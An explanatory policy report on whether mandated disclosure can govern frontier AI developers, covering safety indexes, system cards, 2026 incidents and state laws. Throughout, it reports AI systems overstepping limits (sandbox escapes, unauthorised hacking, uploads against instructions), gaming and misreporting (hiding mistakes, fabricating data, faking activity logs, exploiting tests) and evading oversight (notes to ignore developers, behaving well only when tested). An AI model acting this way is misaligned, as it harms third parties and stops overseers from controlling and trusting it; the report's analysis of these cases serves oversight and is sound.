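*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) reviews compulsory disclosure in lending, medical consent, contracts and other areas, and argues that it usually fails to inform people or improve their decisions. Lawmakers like it because it looks like action and costs the government little. But people face far more disclosures than they could read, and most have more important things to do. Ben-Shahar and Schneider later concluded that lawmakers should abandon mandated disclosure.

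According to Ho and colleagues, even some critics of disclosure once treated Los Angeles's restaurant hygiene grades as a model of simple disclosure. Doubts about the grades' health benefits therefore strengthen the critics' case.

*Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures, and How Not to Judge Their Success* argues that critics should judge a disclosure by its purpose. Some disclosures are meant to help people choose among existing products, while others are meant to make companies improve them. Companies may improve their products even if most customers never read the disclosures. If a restaurant loses one in 20 customers because of its hygiene grade, that could easily be enough to make the owner clean the kitchen.

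The reply is convincing where a few attentive customers can affect a company's income. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are probably right about long documents that ordinary people have to read. Experts can sometimes solve that problem by reading the documents and publishing simpler ratings, as environmental groups do when they rank polluters. Hardly any chatbot user will read a hundred-page system card, but experts could rate those too.

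### What successful disclosure needs

People need a simple measure that is comparable across companies and tracks the harm that matters. Restaurant grades are simple and comparable, and so were surgeons' death rates, but surgeons could improve theirs by avoiding sicker patients. Fung and his coauthors add that disclosure is unlikely to work if people disagree about how to measure improvement, as they do about schools. That is a serious problem for frontier AI, because there is no agreed measure of how safe a model is.

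Someone independent also has to check the disclosed facts. In Los Angeles, health inspectors graded the restaurants. Enron, an energy company, hid huge losses in financial reports approved by an auditor it paid, and investors lost heavily when the company collapsed in 2001.

Customers can't count on voluntary disclosure to tell good companies from bad ones. In theory, companies would publish reliable ratings even if nobody forced them to. Restaurants with an A would post their grade, so customers would assume that the others had a B or worse. Those with a B would then post theirs to show that they did not have a C, and so on. But Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that after Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary grades in 2011, only 58% of inspections led to a grade posted online.

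For disclosure to work, the people who receive the information need a real alternative, which many workers handling dangerous chemicals lacked. Their choices also have to hurt the company, but companies fight hardest against the disclosures that would hurt them most. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that hospital mistakes killed at least 44,000 Americans a year, and it recommended public reporting of serious errors. Groups representing doctors and hospitals helped defeat the proposal in Congress, and six years later hospitals still kept nearly all of this information secret.

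Even when disclosure works, some companies improve more than others. That is acceptable for restaurants but not for every danger. Congress banned leaded gasoline rather than requiring labels and letting drivers choose, because lead can damage children's brains and lawmakers would not accept leaving some communities more exposed than others. Similarly, if one developer's model could help someone start a pandemic, disclosure would be inadequate even if it had made the other developers more careful.

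### Who could act on what AI companies publish?

The same system card or incident report can be useful to one reader and useless to another.

| Audience | What it can do | What this can cost the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot user | Switch to another chatbot | A subscription, or very little if the user pays nothing |
| Business customer | Choose another model or negotiate stricter terms | A large contract |
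| Investor | Sell shares or refuse to buy them | A lower share price and more expensive funding |
| Regulator | Demand more information, and impose fines or restrictions where the law allows | Potentially the right to sell a product |
| Third party | Take precautions, complain publicly or sue | Often nothing |

A chatbot user, like a diner, can easily find a competitor. But no chatbot displays an independent safety grade where people sign up. Reviews from groups such as Common Sense Media come closest, and a parent could use them to choose a chatbot for a teenager. The users in the most danger, such as people in a suicidal crisis or a delusion, are the least able to study test results and compare products. A chatbot that has stored months of a user's conversations is also harder to leave than a restaurant.

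Business customers can do much more with a technical report, because they can pay experts to read it, test several models themselves and choose the safest. A company that had read about PocketOS might insist on approving every deletion.

But a business mostly wants to protect itself. A security firm may want the model that is best at breaking into computers, so a frank report on that ability could help sell the model. Disclosure would then change the firm's choice without making anyone else safer, much like the label that leads shoppers to a fattier cookie.

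Investors have the strongest existing disclosure system, with standard accounts, outside auditors and legal penalties for lying. The fall in polluters' share prices suggests that investors also respond to safety information when it could affect profits. They are much less useful for preventing a catastrophe, because they have nothing more to lose once the company is bankrupt.

Regulators don't need a letter grade, because they can hire specialists and, with the right powers, demand the underlying data. They can also make other people's disclosures more effective. Chemical companies cut their emissions partly to avoid stricter pollution rules. Without the prospect of such rules, they would have had less to fear from the inventory. Disclosure therefore works less well in place of regulation than its record alongside regulation suggests.

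Third parties such as Hugging Face are in the worst position, because they have no purchase to cancel. Neighbors of a chemical plant have the same difficulty, and they depend on reporters, environmental groups and regulators to use emissions figures to put pressure on the company. Third parties endangered by AI systems also need someone with power over the developer to act for them. Otherwise a developer can disclose that its system poses a serious risk to strangers and continue as before without consequence.

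## How complete and reliable are AI companies' own safety reports?

Customers, investors and regulators can make good use of a developer's safety reports only if the reports are accurate and include the facts that matter. But developers decide what to test and mostly decide what to publish, and outsiders can check only part of what they report.

### What the companies publish

Companies write safety frameworks before they know what their next models can do. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Some companies now have more than one. In May, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the EU, but it still bases its decisions on its older Preparedness Framework.

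System cards mostly contain test results, while risk reports argue for a conclusion about how dangerous a model is. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses whether its model Claude Mythos Preview might itself act harmfully, and describes specific ways this could happen. Companies also publish incident notices after something has gone wrong.

### What a reader can check in a system card

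Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, highlights its finding that the model tried to escape from a sandbox, a closed test environment, in 1.5% of test runs. Anthropic emphasized that it had designed these runs to be adversarial, with tasks the model could not solve without escaping.

This is useful to a business that plans to give the model hard jobs, because it shows that the model will sometimes break out when it has no other way to succeed. It doesn't show how often the model would try to break out in ordinary work, where most tasks have a legitimate solution.

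A reader also needs to know the number of runs. Three attempts in 200 runs would be a rate of 1.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 4.3%. With 300 attempts in 20,000 runs, the plausible range would be 1.3% to 1.7%.

Anyone who buys access to Opus 5.5 can test it, but repeating Anthropic's own test is much harder because it requires the same tasks, instructions and sandbox. Readers who can't see the records of the runs also have to trust Anthropic's judgment of what counted as an escape attempt. No reader can confirm from a system card alone that the company left nothing out.

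Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies tend to publish the results of their risk tests but often give too little detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests of its model's abilities. A model that has already seen the test questions in training can get a high score without being very capable.

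Even an accurate warning may not prevent harm. In July 2026, several programmers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission. OpenAI had warned of risks beforehand, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written summary in an incident database.

### Scoring the companies

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities have scored developers' openness since 2023. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, each covering one piece of information a company could disclose. For the 2025 edition, they contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of those submitted their own reports, and the researchers collected the information for the other six. One of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the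 scores.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this exaggerates the decline. The researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies that scored badly: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14), and Midjourney (14). Without those four, the average would have been about 49.

Some of the decline was real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Anthropic and Mistral were among the companies that stopped submitting reports.

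IBM came first with 95 points, the highest score in the index's history. The index measures openness rather than safety, so a company could score well by describing a dangerous model in detail. Only ten of the 100 indicators come under its headings for risks and for the measures developers build into models to reduce them. Others cover topics such as water use and the sources of training data.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade safety itself. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, based on 37 indicators. They used public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute then averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for the two areas closest to disclosure, with the changes in the Stanford score for comparison.

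| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Safety framework | Information sharing | Stanford score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | Down 5 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | Down 14 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | Down 6 (all of Google) |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | Down 29 |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | New in 2025 |
| xAI | F | D | D | New in 2025 |
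| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | New in 2025 |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | Down 37 |

The institute's campaign work affects what it measures. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organized, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reject that statement sincerely and openly, and still lose credit for information sharing. Each expert also decided how much weight to give each indicator, so two experts could grade the same evidence differently.

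A more serious limit is that the institute could not verify what companies told it and had to assume that official reports were true. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. By then, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed an agent with forbidden internet access, but outsiders did not know yet, so the ranking could not take it into account.

Both indexes are still useful for finding what is missing. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published safety framework, and it told Mistral to publish a full one. It based its framework indicators on those of SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings. Five American developers had published fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. If a threshold isn't measurable,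 a reader can't tell whether a company has crossed it.

### Choosing the tests and drawing the conclusions

A company that chooses its own tests can leave out an important one. The institute found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on how well its models could do AI research, an ability that could speed up the development of more dangerous models. xAI may have lacked the staff to run such tests, since the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

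Choosing good tests is also becoming harder for honest companies. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could be dangerous despite a reassuring system card.

Companies sometimes claim more than their tests support. Three days after publishing its risk report on Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic corrected a passage about its monitoring system to clarify that its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the system) had covered only one key component. It also narrowed some statements about future risks to cover only failures like those it had already found in this model.

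Anthropic listed these changes at the front of the report, which is better than making them quietly. But an outsider reading the first version could hardly have caught the mistake about the monitoring system, because only Anthropic and anyone it had given access knew which parts the red team had attacked.

### Models that nobody has released

A company normally publishes a system card when it releases a model, so outsiders may learn nothing about a model that it uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the July break-in. *Catastrophic Liability* cites a related worry that companies may keep their best systems hidden from regulators for long periods while using them to help build the next ones.

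Companies can report on unreleased models when they want to. Anthropic published detailed findings about Mythos Preview even though it had decided not to release it to the public, and OpenAI has since described misbehavior by an unreleased model in its Astra family. Neither company had to reveal its model's design to do so. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before most of its staff start using a model, which would also be a sensible time to publish a report.

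### The incidents of 2026

On September 4, 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German website for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers found roughly 17,000 posts and reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks.

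Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying it had considered the episode similar to cases of misalignment (behavior its developers did not intend) that it had already published. OpenAI added that AI companies have no clear standard for reporting such cases. This is partly reasonable, because nobody could read a separate notice for every odd thing an agent does. But the episode involved someone else's website, and OpenAI alone had decided that the public already knew enough.

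OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on September 16. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe them:

- An unreleased model wrote notes to itself that included instructions to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such notes.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol models tried to hide mistakes and made up missing historical data.
- A model searched public code for exposed access keys, and invented earnings figures when it could not get the real ones.
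- Models twice uploaded material to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
- Models in separate training exercises used an internal software server to exchange requests and answers.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public sites to share it, despite instructions to use only local files.

The earliest of these happened in October 2025, 11 months before OpenAI told the public. The company now promises to report simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which will usually involve third parties, can take longer. So third parties, who have the most reason to want a quick public report, may wait the longest for one, though investigating harm to another organization takes time. Employees can flag a case and appeal to senior leaders if overruled, but the company makes the final decision.

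Anthropic also found its incidents late. The earliest happened in April, according to the company, but it did not begin checking its cybersecurity tests until July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. A week later, it reported that its models had got into the systems of three organizations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, and that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

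*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model had accessed a live database, another had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third had scanned about 9,000 targets. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, announced that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose. As with the German wiki, an outsider revealed the incident first, but this time it happened in a test the outsider was running.

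By September, Anthropic had counted four incidents in tests that the same partner had built. To look for more, it scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. Anthropic reported that this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

That is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show that the search is thorough. A search that detects only 70% of such incidents would still have about a 24% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also used Claude to look for misconduct by Claude, so an independent group should ideally check a sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared.

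Later that month, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents, many not yet public. This does not conflict with the results of Anthropic's search. The incidents Mills described included failed attempts and tests in which researchers were trying to make a model misbehave, and most had caused no known harm. But they showed that the published incidents were a small selection. Outside evaluators given deep access in 2026 also found gaps that the companies' publications had not shown.

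### Who may talk to outside evaluators?

Evaluators get much of their information from a company's staff, so it matters what staff are allowed to tell them. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The researchers denied any misconduct in an open letter a week later.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they broke clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, notes that the company gave no more specifics.

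Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the July break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

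Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what the researchers shared or which rule they broke. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a confidentiality rule while doing what they thought was their job. A company has good reasons to keep some information secret, such as unfixed security flaws.

The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI was entitled to make them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak." OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) invites staff to report possible misconduct to the company even if they are unsure about it. An employee deciding what to tell METR needs equally clear permission. OpenAI could agree in writing with each evaluator on what staff may share, and let the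 evaluator publish a list of requests the company refused.

Meta has the same problem as OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonably well, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticize the company.

### Damaging findings that companies published anyway

AI companies do publish findings that make them look bad. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its Astra model revealed much less about possible misbehavior than before, according to Fortune (2026). This reflects badly on OpenAI because it relies partly on reading its models' reasoning to catch misbehavior. The disclosure gives customers and regulators reason to ask what other safeguards the company has.

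Anthropic's findings about Mythos Preview were also embarrassing. The company explained the bad behavior as attempts to complete a user's task by unwanted means, not as the pursuit of a hidden goal. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* used the findings to challenge this interpretation, arguing that researchers had worried about exactly this kind of failure for decades. The July break-in supports Transformer's view, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to do well on a test.

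Rival developers can also use such reports. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to discover and report its own break-ins, without pressure from customers or investors. Anthropic might otherwise have taken much longer to find them.

Evaluators can also combine the companies' reports. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, though METR found many of the descriptions too thin to grade easily. Because the two companies were not reporting under the same rules, the count can't show whether Anthropic's models misbehave more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic may only have described more of its incidents in detail.

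## What changes when disclosure is required by law?

Frontier developers in the United States used to decide for themselves whether to publish a safety framework. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, and share much of California's wording.

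### What the three laws require

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. As training methods improve, a company may be able to build a leading model with fewer operations than that, and the laws would not cover it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year.

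AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the full text of the California law. A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and the risks of using models internally
- follow that framework
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators
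- send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents to the state
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details, but they have to describe and justify what they removed and keep the uncut original for five years.

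| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone may soon die or be seriously hurt | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Must the company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
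| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who can seek the main fines | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Smaller frontier developers also have to publish a basic report with each model and report critical incidents. But the fines in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignores these duties faces no fine under them.

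New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) goes further than California by requiring developers to describe their safety measures "in detail" and by letting a new office in the state's financial services department write rules requiring more information.

Large developers must also register in New York and Illinois. Registration is much weaker than a license, because the laws give officials no power to reject a developer for being unsafe. A company that fails to register owes $1,000 a day plus its unpaid share of the office's costs.

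The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays only the framework and the audit. It gives no separate date for incident reports, model reports or the ban on false statements, so these duties seem to start with the rest of the law on January 1, 2027. Summaries of the law differ on when its duties begin, and one sentence in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could be read as delaying incident reports until 2028.

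### The company writes the rules

These laws can punish a company for lying about its safety measures or breaking its published promises. They mostly let the company decide which promises to make, and so how much risk is acceptable. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

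Suppose one developer promises that an outside evaluator will test every new model before its staff use it, and another promises to consider outside testing where appropriate. Both consider a test, decide it would take too long, and skip it. They took the same risk, but only the first has broken the law.

A developer can also weaken a promise that has become inconvenient. It has to publish the new version of its framework, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change. The public can then criticize the change, but no official has to approve it.

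New York's legislature originally wanted to limit conduct as well. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state laws, the first version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing any model they determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The legislature agreed to bring the law closer to California's and dropped the ban on release.

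Illinois's audits will make it harder for a developer to break a promise secretly. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can read the documents unredacted, and the developer must publish the audit report, with any permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor could therefore discover that a risk assessment is missing, which readers of a system card wouldn't know. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer complied with the law, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

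### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in its filing to sell shares. That averages about $7.7 million an hour, so a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of revenue, and the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois about 23 minutes.

The fines matter more to smaller companies. For a developer that only just qualifies as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is about 17.5 hours of revenue. New York's legislature first passed a bill with maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, but the final agreement cut them by 90%. Even $30 million would be about four hours of Anthropic's revenue.

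Fines are also small compared with the harm these laws address. If a developer caused $1 billion in damage by ignoring its framework, California's maximum fine for one violation would be 0.1% of the damage. The total could be higher if a court found many violations, but SB 53 does not specify how to count them, so a company that left a safeguard off for 60 days might have committed one violation or 60.

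A company that cared only about money would not spend $400 million on a precaution to avoid a $1 million fine. It might well pay for a compliance officer, though, because publishing a document and keeping it accurate costs little. The fines therefore encourage companies to disclose accurately, but they are far too small to make a developer delay an important model.

### Why California did not require a report on the July break-in

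SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois use the same list:

1. Somebody steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

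Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth kind could apply. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, an official at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told lawmakers on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold." KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the type of test OpenAI was running.

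Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read that exclusion more narrowly. They argue that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to elicit deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better. They still doubt that the break-in was reportable, because it was unclear whether the agents had tried to deceive OpenAI, and it would be even harder to show that the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

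Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before METR and Redwood Research reported in late August that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That finding makes deception much easier to show. Hundreds of agents attacking an outside company together also seems like fair evidence of a higher risk, but an official could reasonably disagree because the damage was small. The more basic problem is that a developer has to resolve these questions before it knows whether to report, although the report is meant to help officials resolve them.

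With a broader definition, the length of the deadline would have mattered. If OpenAI had been required to report the hijacked server that its staff discovered on July 5, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 8, the day before the break-in at Hugging Face began. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on July 20, a week after the break-in ended.

An earlier report might not have prevented the attack, because none of the three laws lets an official order a developer to stop a test. Hugging Face might not have heard about it either, because these reports are confidential. They also need to contain little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. Still, someone at OpenAI would have had to explain in writing what was happening on that server.

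### Alleged breaches

The first known allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and blamed ambiguous wording in its own framework, according to Nolan (2026). The dispute suggests a weakness in the law, because a company that writes an unclear promise can later argue about what it meant.

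The group's later accusations are more specific. OpenAI promised in its Frontier Governance Framework to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it one of three tiers for each. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra.

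OpenAI is "confident" that it complies. It published risk assessments for these models, but it used its older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project points out that this framework has no assessment for loss of control. If OpenAI never assessed that risk, it seems to have broken its newer framework. If it did, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment with the model.

The allegations show that mandatory disclosure can help outsiders. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's promises with its system cards without inside information. But only the attorney general can seek a fine. State Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

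### What else gives the laws force

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI under laws older than SB 53. He filed the suit in San Francisco on November 16, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. Under the older laws, Bonta can ask the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, as well as to fine it.

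The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled people by describing its test environments as secure and closely monitored, and that it broke its internal policies. It also states that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, but if the figure is right, an investigation uncovered far more than SB 53's incident reports were likely to.

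California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His complaint accuses the company of answering with little more than public material and redacted messages. Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) quotes him as saying he is "looking very closely" at Anthropic too.

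The three disclosure laws also leave existing rights to sue in place, so complying with them does not give a developer immunity. Illinois's failed SB 3444 would have given developers immunity for publishing documents. Private plaintiffs can't sue for the fines under the three laws, but a damages award based partly on a developer's failure to follow its own framework could cost it far more.

Whistleblowers may be the best source of information about broken promises. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

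The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, though the state's general whistleblower law covers others who report lawbreaking. The AI law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so it might not protect an OpenAI researcher who gave METR information. New York's law has no such protection.

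Reputation also matters, particularly to a developer that sells to cautious businesses. After the July break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Goryachev, a technology blogger, the company wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Both changes would address failures OpenAI had just had to explain in public. They would also bind its competitors, which may have made them easier for OpenAI to support.

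### What federal law leaves out

No federal law generally requires a developer to report dangerous behavior by a model. Merken and Scarcella describe several narrower duties:

| Rule | When a company has to report | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Securities rules | A public company has a cybersecurity incident that matters to investors (four business days) | Private companies, and incidents too small to affect investors |
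| State laws on data breaches | A breach exposes certain personal information | A model that escapes without exposing such information |
| Federal rules for industries such as health care and finance | A covered company's breach exposes personal information | Most AI testing |

These rules were written mainly for companies that suffer a break-in, but a frontier developer may cause one. In the Hugging Face case, for instance, Hugging Face would normally have had to notify people about exposed data. A model that deceived its testers but never got outside its developer's systems would probably not trigger any of these rules.

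In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

The inquiry gives federal officials a way to see records that no law requires the companies to publish, though it does not show that either company did anything wrong. The FTC's power over deception has the same limit as the state laws, since a developer that openly admits to taking a huge risk has not deceived anyone. Its power over unfair practices could reach further, but the agency generally has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.

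One bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous behavior by their AI systems, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. This requirement would cover much of what the present rules miss.

### Is disclosure the right place to start?

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, emphasized transparency and reporting. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, then used the report's findings in SB 53. Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law in July 2025.

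Supporters of starting with disclosure have three main arguments. First, developers know far more about their models than lawmakers do, so compulsory reports give lawmakers the evidence to write better rules later. Second, the reports add little work, because large developers already publish most of this material and SB 53 lets them use a system card for the model report. Third, safety testing is changing so fast that a law requiring a particular test could soon be out of date, as Anthropic argued in its proposal. For example, models might now recognize a test that lawmakers chose in 2025.

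The last argument is persuasive about test methods but much less so about basic precautions. It was already clear that a company should monitor agents it is teaching to hack. The argument also doesn't justify leaving out audits, which can adapt as methods improve. The expert report itself supported outside evaluation, but SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use it.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the July break-in, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have put state policy about two years ahead. But it might not have prevented the attack, because a yearly audit could easily miss a monitoring failure that lasted a few weeks. Newsom had argued that SB 1047 could give people a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. The same objection applies to SB 53, which he signed, because it also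 covers only very large models.

Later events give some support to both sides. Within a year of SB 53, New York had adopted a shorter reporting deadline and Illinois had added audits, so a modest first law can lead to stronger ones. Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But New York also dropped its limit on releasing dangerous models, and the first compulsory audits will not begin until 2028.

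The argument that disclosure builds evidence works only if the laws collect the right evidence. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report unexpected or dangerous abilities and security failures, even when nobody gets hurt. They also want regular reports on unreleased models, with minimum standards for the underlying risk assessments. Without such standards, a developer has a reason to do fewer assessments, because SB 53 requires it to send the state a summary only of those it has done.

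California must begin publishing a yearly summary of critical safety incidents in 2027, without naming the companies. If the state keeps to its reading of the law, the first summary will leave out the break-in at Hugging Face.

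## Can companies hold themselves back without being forced?

The new state laws let developers write their own promises, so the laws achieve little unless companies make demanding promises and keep them when doing so becomes expensive.

A promise that really restrains a company has four parts:

- a trigger, which is the event that brings the promise into force
- an action that the company will then take
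- a judge, who decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the company has done enough
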